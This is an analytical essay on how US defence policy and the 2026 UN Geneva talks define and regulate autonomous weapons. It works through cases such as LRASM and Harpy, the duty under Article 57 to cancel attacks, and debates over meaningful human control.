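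The directive determines when a weapon needs review beyond the normal procurement process. It doesn't ban any kind of weapon, though according to Lawfare, many people inside and outside the Pentagon have believed that it does. The 2023 revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

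### Three classes

The directive defines two main classes of weapon, autonomous and semi-autonomous, and a subclass of autonomous weapons that an operator supervises. The examples below are inferences from the definitions, not official classifications.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Harpy in its fully autonomous form |
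| Operator-supervised autonomous | The same, but designed so that operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Semi-autonomous | Intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | HARM fired at a known radar |

The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it appeared, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning hasn't changed.

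A "specific target group" has to be a particular formation of tanks, flight of aircraft or flotilla of ships, not a type of target such as one model of tank. By this test, the Brimstone salvo near Sebha was semi-autonomous, because NATO had located that concentration of vehicles beforehand. A drone that searches a stretch of road for any fuel tanker and attacks without an operator's approval is autonomous.

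Some weapons fit both definitions. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to attack only what an operator has selected. If an American unit had a Hornet drone that could attack lorries unaided, but the unit required an operator to approve every strike, the drone would meet both definitions. Whether such a weapon needs review depends on its intended use, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use.

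The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones. These are the weapons a crew can most easily steer away after launch.

### What the seeker may see when it switches on

The directive can class a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous, even though nobody may be watching when it finds its target. For the missile to qualify, the operator's tactics and procedures must "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket" are the ones the operator selected. The basket is the area or volume in which the seeker can detect a target when it activates.

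A pilot who fires beyond visual range meets this condition by timing and aiming the shot so that only the intended aircraft should be in front of the seeker. If no other aircraft is there, the result is the same as locking the missile on to the intended one before launch.

The directive says to maximise the probability but sets no minimum, so even the highest achievable probability may be low. It also doesn't define "target". If the word covers only things that a commander might want to attack, a fishing boat in the basket wouldn't breach the condition, even though the missile might hit it. Hitting the boat would count as an "unintended engagement", which the directive separately requires designers to make less likely.

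### LRASM: one chosen ship among others

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which Lockheed Martin makes for American forces, is a hard case for this definition. Its users fire it at a chosen ship, but the ship can move during the flight, and the missile has to find it among other ships.

The search area grows quickly with time. A ship moving at speed *v* could, after a time *t*, be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*. If there are on average *ρ* other ships per square kilometre, scattered at random, the chance *P* that none of them is in the circle is

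*P = e^(−ρπ(vt)²)*

Suppose the target can move at 55 km/h, about 30 knots, and there is one other ship per 1,000 square kilometres:

| Time since the last known position | Radius of the circle | Chance that no other ship is in it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.6 km | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 9.2 km | 77% |
| 20 minutes | 18.3 km | 35% |

A missile flying at 900 km/h covers 300 kilometres in 20 minutes. If nobody updates the ship's position during that time, there will probably be at least one other ship in the area the missile has to search. An update by data link resets the time since the ship's position was last known, so a link can help keep a missile within the seeker-view condition even if nobody ever uses it to abort an attack.

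Good tactics can't always keep other ships out of the seeker's view, and LRASM is built to pick out its target when several ships are in view. The case for calling it semi-autonomous therefore has to rest on another part of the definition. That part allows a weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets by itself and to home in on selected ones, provided that an operator keeps control over the decision to select. On this reading, the crew selects a destroyer, and the missile compares the ships it detects only to find that destroyer.

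How the directive classes the missile depends on its orders. The missile is semi-autonomous if the crew sends it against a particular destroyer, or chooses a particular flotilla and lets the missile select the ship. It is autonomous if the crew sends it to find any destroyer of a certain class in a given area, even though the seeker and software can be the same in all three cases. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the Pentagon's definitions as imprecise for a similar reason, since many existing weapons fit more than one of them depending on the mode.

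### Who made the choice?

Critics see the semi-autonomous class as a way around the review. Gubrud (2015), writing about the original directive, argued that it gave a green light to any weapon that could be classed as semi-autonomous, including weapons intended to kill people. LRASM is an example of the problem they describe. If the missile compares a destroyer with a ferry and homes in on the destroyer, the safety of the ferry's passengers depended on the missile's comparison, but under the directive the choice counts as the crew's.

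Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, asked in an article from the Future of Life Institute whether "select" in the Pentagon's definition meant "detect". The 2023 directive defines target selection as identifying a target or group "for engagement", but a semi-autonomous weapon is also allowed to identify potential targets by itself. The difference is the decision to attack. After launch, a homing missile attacks whatever it identifies as its target, with no further decision needed.

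Defenders reply that the operator has already made the decision that matters. The Council on Foreign Relations does not class fire-and-forget bombs as autonomous, nor loitering munitions that wait for the right moment to attack a target a person has designated. A soldier who chooses a ship and fires at it has selected it in any ordinary sense, and a better seeker makes the missile more likely to hit that ship. Robert Work defended the CBU-105 on similar grounds.

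This reply is convincing when every target the weapon might select is lawful. If an officer has decided to attack ten tanks in open country, it makes little moral difference whether the weapon selects the fourth tank or the seventh. The reply is much weaker when the weapon has to distinguish a warship from a ferry, because the officer decided to attack only the warship and relies on software to identify it. The directive puts both cases in the same class because the class depends on intention, so a missile that hits the ferry is still semi-autonomous. Its error rate is a matter for testing, which the directive requires for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

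A better rule would require senior review when the weapon may have to distinguish its target from civilian objects in the seeker's view. That would cover the anti-ship missile LRASM in a busy strait but not a missile fired at a lone aircraft.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much the exemption matters in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The services may have built nothing that needed the review, or they may have classified their weapons so that none needed it. The directive now calls for officials to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, which would help an inspector but not the public.

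### When the link fails or the attack overruns

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete an attack within the period, area and other limits that their commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't must end the attack or get further input from an operator before it continues. Brimstone's preset self-destruct distance is a simple way to meet such a rule. But the rule doesn't restrict how wide the limits are, and it doesn't help if the weapon attacks the wrong vehicle inside the permitted area.

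The 2023 directive has no separate rule for a weapon that loses contact with its operator, so its other provisions govern that case. A drone whose operator has marked a lorry may continue its attack on the lorry after the link breaks, as long as it stays within its limits. If it exceeds them, it has to end the attack, because it can no longer get further input from its operator. If it loses track of the lorry and searches for another one, it is selecting a target by itself, which a semi-autonomous weapon may not do.

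The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and designers must minimise the consequences of failures. It defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which expressly doesn't mean making the risk as low as possible by never attacking. The directive therefore doesn't require the cautious default of the Blaze interceptor, which destroys itself when it loses its link.

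### Defensive weapons that skip the senior review

The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the senior review, joined by the head of research before development and the head of procurement before fielding. They verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

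Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, three groups are exempt:

| Exempt weapon | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Operator-supervised defence of bases with people in them, or of crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft | Local defence against urgent or saturation attacks, and only against equipment |
| Operator-supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Only against equipment |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming | Only against equipment |

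The first exemption would cover Patriot in automatic mode. An aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with a pilot in it, so the limit to equipment targets might not have protected Nathan White in 2003.

The threat of saturation attacks is a good reason for this exemption, but it tends to cover the weapons whose operators have the least time to use an override. The second exemption is harder to justify on grounds of urgency, because the attack doesn't have to be urgent or large, and if the defence holds its fire by mistake, the immediate loss may be a boat with no one aboard.

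### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", so the level can differ from one weapon to another. Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, they can also exercise this judgement before launch, when deciding which weapon to use, where and against what.

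The phrase therefore doesn't by itself require a standby override. A missile with no data link can satisfy it, and so can an unsupervised autonomous weapon if the reviewers agree. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, watch a live picture or have a minimum number of seconds to intervene.

Weapons in the operator-supervised class do need an override. For them, the directive covers parts of all four questions about whether it can work:

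| Question | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the error? | Clear feedback on the system's status | A view of the target and its surroundings |
| Is there time? | The ability to end engagements before "unacceptable" damage occurs | The number of seconds, and how much damage is acceptable |
| Does a link reach the weapon? | Some means of ending an engagement | Whether it works on a missile already in flight |
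| Is the person authorised and ready? | Training, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Authority to stop an attack without asking, and the length of a watch |

The time requirement could be demanding. If tests showed that operators usually pressed the button too late, the weapon would arguably not belong in the supervised class and lose its exemption from review. But officials could also decide that one mistaken shot is an acceptable level of damage if the crew can prevent a second.

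For weapons that use artificial intelligence, the directive adds the Pentagon's ethical principles. One of them calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This comes closest to a general duty to provide an override, but it sets no time limit. Someone also has to notice the unintended behaviour first, and a seeker gives no warning when it has matched the wrong object.

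Approval has the same weakness if the person giving it can't check the target. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and act before it caused harm.

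### The update ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Almost two weeks after it, Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the policy in force.

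The memorandum doesn't prescribe new definitions, but it requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator's ability to stop a drone before impact would meet that standard, but arguably so would an engineer's ability to correct the software after the drone has hit the wrong target.

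A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid update if the new text shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in *Just Security*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

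NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a possible larger change in another Pentagon document, targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. In a chapter about the future, the doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If those actions include attacks, the human's role would change from approving an attack to being able to stop one. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

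Congress may also set limits. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that the House and Senate were still negotiating the final text. A law would be harder to change than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite alone. But a provision that guarantees only human authority would not ensure that the person who has it can see the target and still reach the weapon.

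## The Geneva text of 2026 and the duty to call off an attack

Under the American directive, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on what its users intend. In September 2026 a United Nations expert group in Geneva instead described autonomous weapons by what they can do. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

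The group met formally for 30 days over three years to write a "set of elements of an instrument", the building blocks of possible rules. It adopted them on 4 September. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the elements "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that they fell well short of his country's expectations because a few delegations had demanded changes at the last minute. The final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is not a treaty and binds nobody, but negotiators of any later treaty will probably start from it.

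### What a weapon is capable of

The group's working draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. An earlier draft, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, had only "select and engage", and delegates argued at length over the word "identify". If a weapon must perform all three functions to qualify, the text excludes one that selects and attacks targets by itself but leaves identification to a person.

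The characterisation became paragraph 25 of the September text. A few hours before the group adopted the text, in den Bosch put on record how delegates understood the paragraph. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and that neither the purpose a system was built for nor its primary function matters. He added that the group had considered proposals based on those criteria but had not adopted them.

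Advertising a drone as operator-controlled, as STM now does with the Kargu-2, therefore doesn't take it outside paragraph 25 if it can still attack by itself. On the most natural reading, a standby override doesn't either. A Patriot battery in automatic mode can engage a track without anybody's intervention, even when somebody in the van could intervene. The American directive has a separate class for such supervised weapons and exempts many of them from review, but In den Bosch mentioned no such class.

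A capability test is hard for outsiders to apply because they can rarely check what a weapon can do. Analysts still disagree about whether a Harop can strike without its operator, so they would also disagree about whether paragraph 25 covers it.

The word "lethal" caused a separate dispute, because a Harpy usually targets equipment. Under the December draft, a weapon is not excluded merely because someone can use it without killing anyone. South Korea wanted to add "with lethal force" to the opening sentence. In den Bosch answered that capability also governs the manner of engagement, so a weapon that could kill is covered even when it destroys an unattended radar.

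### A particular formation, or any tank

People always make some decisions before a weapon selects its own target, so the group had to settle which decisions mean the weapon is not autonomous. Under paragraph 25(a), a weapon still fits the description of an autonomous weapon even if people have set its potential targets or their characteristics, but not if they have determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets".

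In den Bosch explained that a specific group, such as a particular formation, is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If people name only a class of objects and the system selects which of them to attack, the weapon remains autonomous. This is close to the American notion of a "specific target group".

Several governments thought the second sentence too generous, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final session. Bangladesh, supported by Colombia and Panama, wanted the words reordered as "a group of specific targets", to make clear that a person had determined each target and not just the group. Spain thought the chair's insertion of "specific" added nothing, but would accept it if the word stayed before "group". The order would matter for the CBU-105,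 because its crew chooses a cluster of vehicles and its submunitions select targets within that cluster. The weapon is probably excluded under the wording that in den Bosch explained, but under Bangladesh's wording it would be excluded only if somebody had picked out each vehicle.

Ireland objected that the sentence ignores time and distance. The longer a weapon operates, its delegate argued, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. If that assessment has a constant chance of going out of date, at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it still holds after *t* hours is

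*P = e^(−λt)*

If assessments became invalid at an illustrative rate of 5 per cent an hour, one would be 99.97 per cent likely to hold after a 20-second Brimstone flight and 64 per cent likely after nine hours, the endurance IAI claims for its loitering weapons. Brazil proposed adding a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack, which would have distinguished these cases. Ireland, New Zealand and Nigeria supported this. In den Bosch's recorded understanding contains no time limit.

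Paragraph 25 would probably have these results for the weapons described earlier. They are inferences from the chair's explanation, and no government has endorsed them.

| Weapon and use | What people have determined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy searching an area | Radar signatures and an area | Autonomous |
| Brimstone, radar only, sent to find any armoured vehicle | A class of vehicle and an area | Autonomous |
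| Brimstone, radar only, fired at the vehicles near Sebha | A particular concentration | Excluded |
| Drone that can only follow a lorry its pilot has marked | One lorry | Excluded |
| Drone that can also hunt by itself, used only with approval | One lorry, after the software proposes it | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the opening sentence concerns what a weapon can do, while the exclusion concerns what people did before an attack. If capability decides, a Hornet that can attack lorries unaided is autonomous even in a corps that requires approval for every strike. The same drone could be autonomous on one flight and not on the next if the operator's choice decides. The chair's emphasis on capability favours the first reading, but a treaty would have to make this explicit because the two readings lead to different duties.

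The characterisation in paragraph 25 separates weapons by who selected the target, regardless of whether a supervisor can still stop the attack. It therefore excludes a drone with target lock that is following a lorry marked by a person, even if jamming has cut the link and nobody can stop the drone from following the lorry into a crowd. Any protection for the people in the crowd has to come from other rules.

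### Switching the weapon off

The December draft asked states to ensure that somebody can deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. This was one of five measures for securing human judgement and control. The others included limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and a rule that the weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without a person.

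The measure is weaker than it first appears. It says that states "should" take it, a word that diplomats use for recommendations, and its "and/or" means that a self-destruct mechanism alone is enough. The original Brimstone would comply because it has a preset self-destruct distance, even though its crew can't stop it from hitting a bus that it has misidentified as a tank. It is less clear that the Harpy would comply. It breaks off its attack when a radar goes silent but then resumes searching, which probably doesn't count as deactivation.

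The text does not define "timely" either. If it means before the weapon strikes a wrong target, a supervisor needs at least 5 to 10 seconds between the error becoming visible and the strike. If it means before the end of the mission, recalling a drone after its first mistaken attack would also be timely.

The evidence that this measure survived into the adopted text is indirect. In August the ICRC commented on the July draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It praised the detail of the control measures and objected to two omissions, neither of which concerned deactivation. On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch went through his latest changes and didn't list this measure among them. Human Rights Watch later listed what Russia, the United States and others had weakened, and deactivation isn't on that list.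 The measure therefore probably survived in some form, but not necessarily in the December wording.

The known cuts to the text also affect an operator supervising a weapon. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, was still trying on 3 September to save these terms by explaining them more fully, because some delegations did not accept them as part of the law of armed conflict. Operators have trouble recognising a wrong attack in time if they can't predict what the weapon will attack, and they have little to check if their display shows no reason for the weapon's choice.

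The final version also dropped ethical considerations and references to design and development. An abort function depends largely on design, since a crew can't add a data link to a missile after launch. The chair himself removed a paragraph on manufacturing, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations had rejected its use of "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

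### Article 57

Those existing duties come mainly from Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of hostilities. Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. For attacks it adds more exact ones:

| Duty | Who has it | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the objectives are military | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | Everything feasible |
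| Choose means and methods that spare civilians | The same people | All feasible precautions |
| Refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm | The same people | No exception |
| Cancel or suspend the attack | The article names nobody | When it "becomes apparent" that the objective isn't military or that the expected civilian harm is excessive |

"Feasible" is usually taken to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An army doesn't have to send soldiers into a minefield, even if that is the only way to verify a target.

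The article protects civilians but not the attacker's own side, so the Patriot crews who shot down allied airmen didn't break it. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, so the article doesn't bind them as treaty law. However, the ICRC holds that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contains similar duties.

In Kabul, children appeared on the screen, the crew launched the weapon, and a warning may have come during its flight. This sequence matters because the duty to cancel depends on what becomes apparent, and a child whom the camera records but nobody recognises may not count as apparent. A crew that sees a child and carries on may break this duty, while a crew that misses the child through carelessness may instead have broken the duty to verify or the duty of constant care.

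### Who judges, and when

Article 57 assumes that somebody knows what the attack is aimed at. With a weapon that selects its own target, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person operating it may not know which object it will strike, or where and when. The ICRC and the legal scholar Aurel Sari draw opposite conclusions from this. The ICRC's argument, as the Lieber Institute presents it, can be set out in steps:

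1. Only people may make the legal judgements that an attack requires.
2. The attack begins when a person activates the weapon.
3. After activation, nobody judges the individual target.
4. People must therefore be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful.

Almost every government accepts part of the first step. The December draft states that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". But a person can use a machine to help fulfil a duty. A pilot who checks another aircraft's transponder reply is using equipment for some of the verification, and nobody thinks this is unlawful. The ICRC's premise is more persuasive for the judgement about excessive harm, which weighs civilian lives against a military advantage. A Harpy's seeker has no data on either.

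The second step depends on what an attack is. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". A Harpy that circles for nine hours, finds no target and crashes into an empty field has done no violence to anyone, so it is odd to call the whole flight an attack. But dating the attack from activation has one advantage for civilians, because the duty to cancel then runs for all nine hours. If the attack began only with the dive, that duty would last less than a minute, and the crew would have no picture from the weapon and no link to it. Before the dive, the crew would have only the vaguer duty of constant care.

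Sari objects that when the weapon is activated, there is not yet an individual target to judge. The treaty's wording supports him, because Article 57 refers to verifying "the objectives to be attacked", and approving rocket launchers as a category does not verify any individual objective.

It doesn't follow that the machine may do the checking. If nobody can verify the target at activation and nobody looks again, then either the weapon's recognition software counts as verification or there was none. Treating the software as verification raises the question of how good it has to be, and the answer depends on where the weapon is used. Suppose that an area holds *m* launchers and *c* civilian vehicles, and that the software recognises a share *s* of the launchers and mistakes a share *f* of the civilian vehicles for them. The share of its matches that are wrong is

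*fc ÷ (sm + fc)*

Suppose an area contains 10 launchers, and the software recognises 95 per cent of them but also mistakes 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles for launchers. If there are 10 civilian vehicles in the area, about 0.5 per cent of the matches are wrong, but if there are 1,000, 34 per cent are. Only people who know the area can tell which figure applies. So even if the machine is allowed to verify the object, a person has to establish, when activating the weapon, that its verification is reliable in that area.

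This brings the two sides closer in practice than they are in theory. In an empty desert with a known enemy column, the crew can satisfy the ICRC, and Sari's problem hardly arises, because almost anything the weapon identifies as a launcher will be one. In a town, the weapon fails the ICRC's standard, while a defender of machine verification has to show that the error rate is low enough. They differ most over places in between, such as a supply road with some civilian traffic.

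The third step is true of Brimstone's radar mode and of a Harpy without a link, but not of every weapon that selects its own target. The pilot in the Swedish test could have checked the engineering vehicle after the drone chose it and before it dropped the charge. Where such a check is possible, a person can judge the actual object, which meets both Sari's objection that the object itself must be judged and the ICRC's concern that a person must do the judging. Requiring approval ensures this, since the weapon doesn't attack until somebody has looked. A standby override ensures it only if the supervisor has a usable picture and enough time, and actually looks.

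### Does the duty to cancel require an abort function?

Under Article 57, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" when its unlawfulness becomes apparent, and that clause doesn't include the word "feasible". A strict reader could conclude that an army must always be able to cancel an attack, and must therefore build an abort into every weapon, because it can't comply once it has launched a weapon that nobody can recall.

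The history of the rule counts against this reading. The governments that wrote it in 1977 knew that nobody can recall an artillery shell, and they didn't outlaw artillery. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty falls only on those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend an attack. The duty in the ICRC's study of customary law is likewise to do everything feasible to cancel. Most armies are likely to prefer this more lenient reading, under which an abort function must be used if a weapon has one, but weapons don't have to be built with one.

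Under the lenient reading, though, the duty starts only when a reason to cancel becomes apparent, so an army can avoid it by not looking. The crew of a Harpy without a data link would never have to cancel an attack, because they would never learn of a reason to. The crew of a Harop, which has a camera, might have to do so often. A rule meant to protect civilians would then place a heavier burden on the army that bought the better equipment.

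The duty to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack partly closes this gap. Suppose an aircraft crew is carrying both versions of Brimstone and attacking a pickup truck on a street. If a laser-guided shot lets them steer the missile away from a passer-by, and they have time to hold the laser on the target, the duty favours the laser-guided version. Article 57 can thus require an army to use a weapon with an abort function when it has one available and the situation allows it, but it doesn't require the army to buy one.

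What is feasible also changes with the technology. A gunner can't suspend a shell in flight, but a loitering drone can go back to circling, using only a few minutes' fuel. A commander who declines to suspend a drone attack while an operator takes a second look therefore has a weaker excuse than a gunner who has already fired. When jamming has cut the link, nobody can suspend the attack, so the commander has to take precautions earlier, when choosing the road, the hour and what the drone will do if it loses contact.

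A design rule would go beyond all this. The December draft's measure on deactivation is the closest the Geneva group is known to have come to one. If states wanted a person to be able to stop a particular attack, they would have to remove the measure's "and/or". They would also have to exempt some defences against incoming missiles, or accept that those defences would have an override nobody could use in time.

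### Constant control, appropriate control and meaningful control

Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus with a long statement on how it reads the text. It said the references to control and human judgement don't "establish new legal standards" beyond existing law or require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. It also understands paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand.

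The first of these readings seems to describe current law accurately, since a requirement of constant control would outlaw every fire-and-forget missile. But it leaves open which phases need control. A government could accept that the drone may fly to the area without a human steering it, and still insist that a person check the target before the dive. Türkiye doesn't specify in its statement which phases it means. If it is always enough for a person to authorise the parameters, the weapon may go from search to impact without anyone checking the target.

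Russia told the preparatory meeting that it sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It called human control an important element of compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that war does. They might, if they hit the right vehicle more often than a frightened crew would, but nobody can test that claim against a common standard if each state decides for itself what control means.

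Like Russia, the United States opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Its reasons may differ from Russia's, and it already has its own directive.

Campaigners want a binding rule requiring meaningful human control. In a March statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. The coalition wants to prohibit weapons that people can't meaningfully control and weapons that target people, and to regulate the rest.

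The December draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. "Meaningful" implies a minimum level of control in every setting, whereas "context-appropriate" lets the level vary. A government could argue that very little is appropriate when twenty missiles are on the way. At the September session, a campaign group and a German political foundation held a side event whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

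Neither adjective sets a clear standard by itself. Sharkey thinks an operator needs full awareness of the target area, while Work accepts a human decision about a group of vehicles, and each could call his standard meaningful. A supervisor who sees only a map marker and has three seconds to call off the attack would fail Sharkey's test, but whether that supervisor would fail a treaty's test depends on whether the treaty includes requirements for images and time.

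The two additions the ICRC proposed in August are easier to check. One would prohibit autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people. The other would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. That would rule out targets like the bus in the ICRC's example, which carries soldiers for a while but is back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A tank doesn't return to civilian use this way, so a judgement made when the weapon is activated stays valid for longer.

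Under the second rule, a Harpy could still search for air-defence radars and a Brimstone for armour. A Hornet without an operator probably couldn't search for fuel tankers, because whether an ordinary tanker lorry is a military objective depends on what it carries and for whom. The rule would not protect civilians standing beside a real radar. An earlier draft contained a limit to protect them, but it was gone by July.

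### Two more years

The convention's parties met for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

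By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the ICRC. But a majority can't decide anything under the convention. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed tighter limits by dragging out the talks. It also lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one. Ukraine might give up less than expected, since a drone that only follows a lorry its pilot has marked would probably fall outside paragraph 25.

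The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons the law of armed conflict can prohibit and which it can only regulate. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group will develop the text and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

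Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both views are reasonable. After more than a decade of discussion, governments have agreed for the first time to draft something. But states that oppose binding rules gave up very little by agreeing, because they can still block them in 2028.
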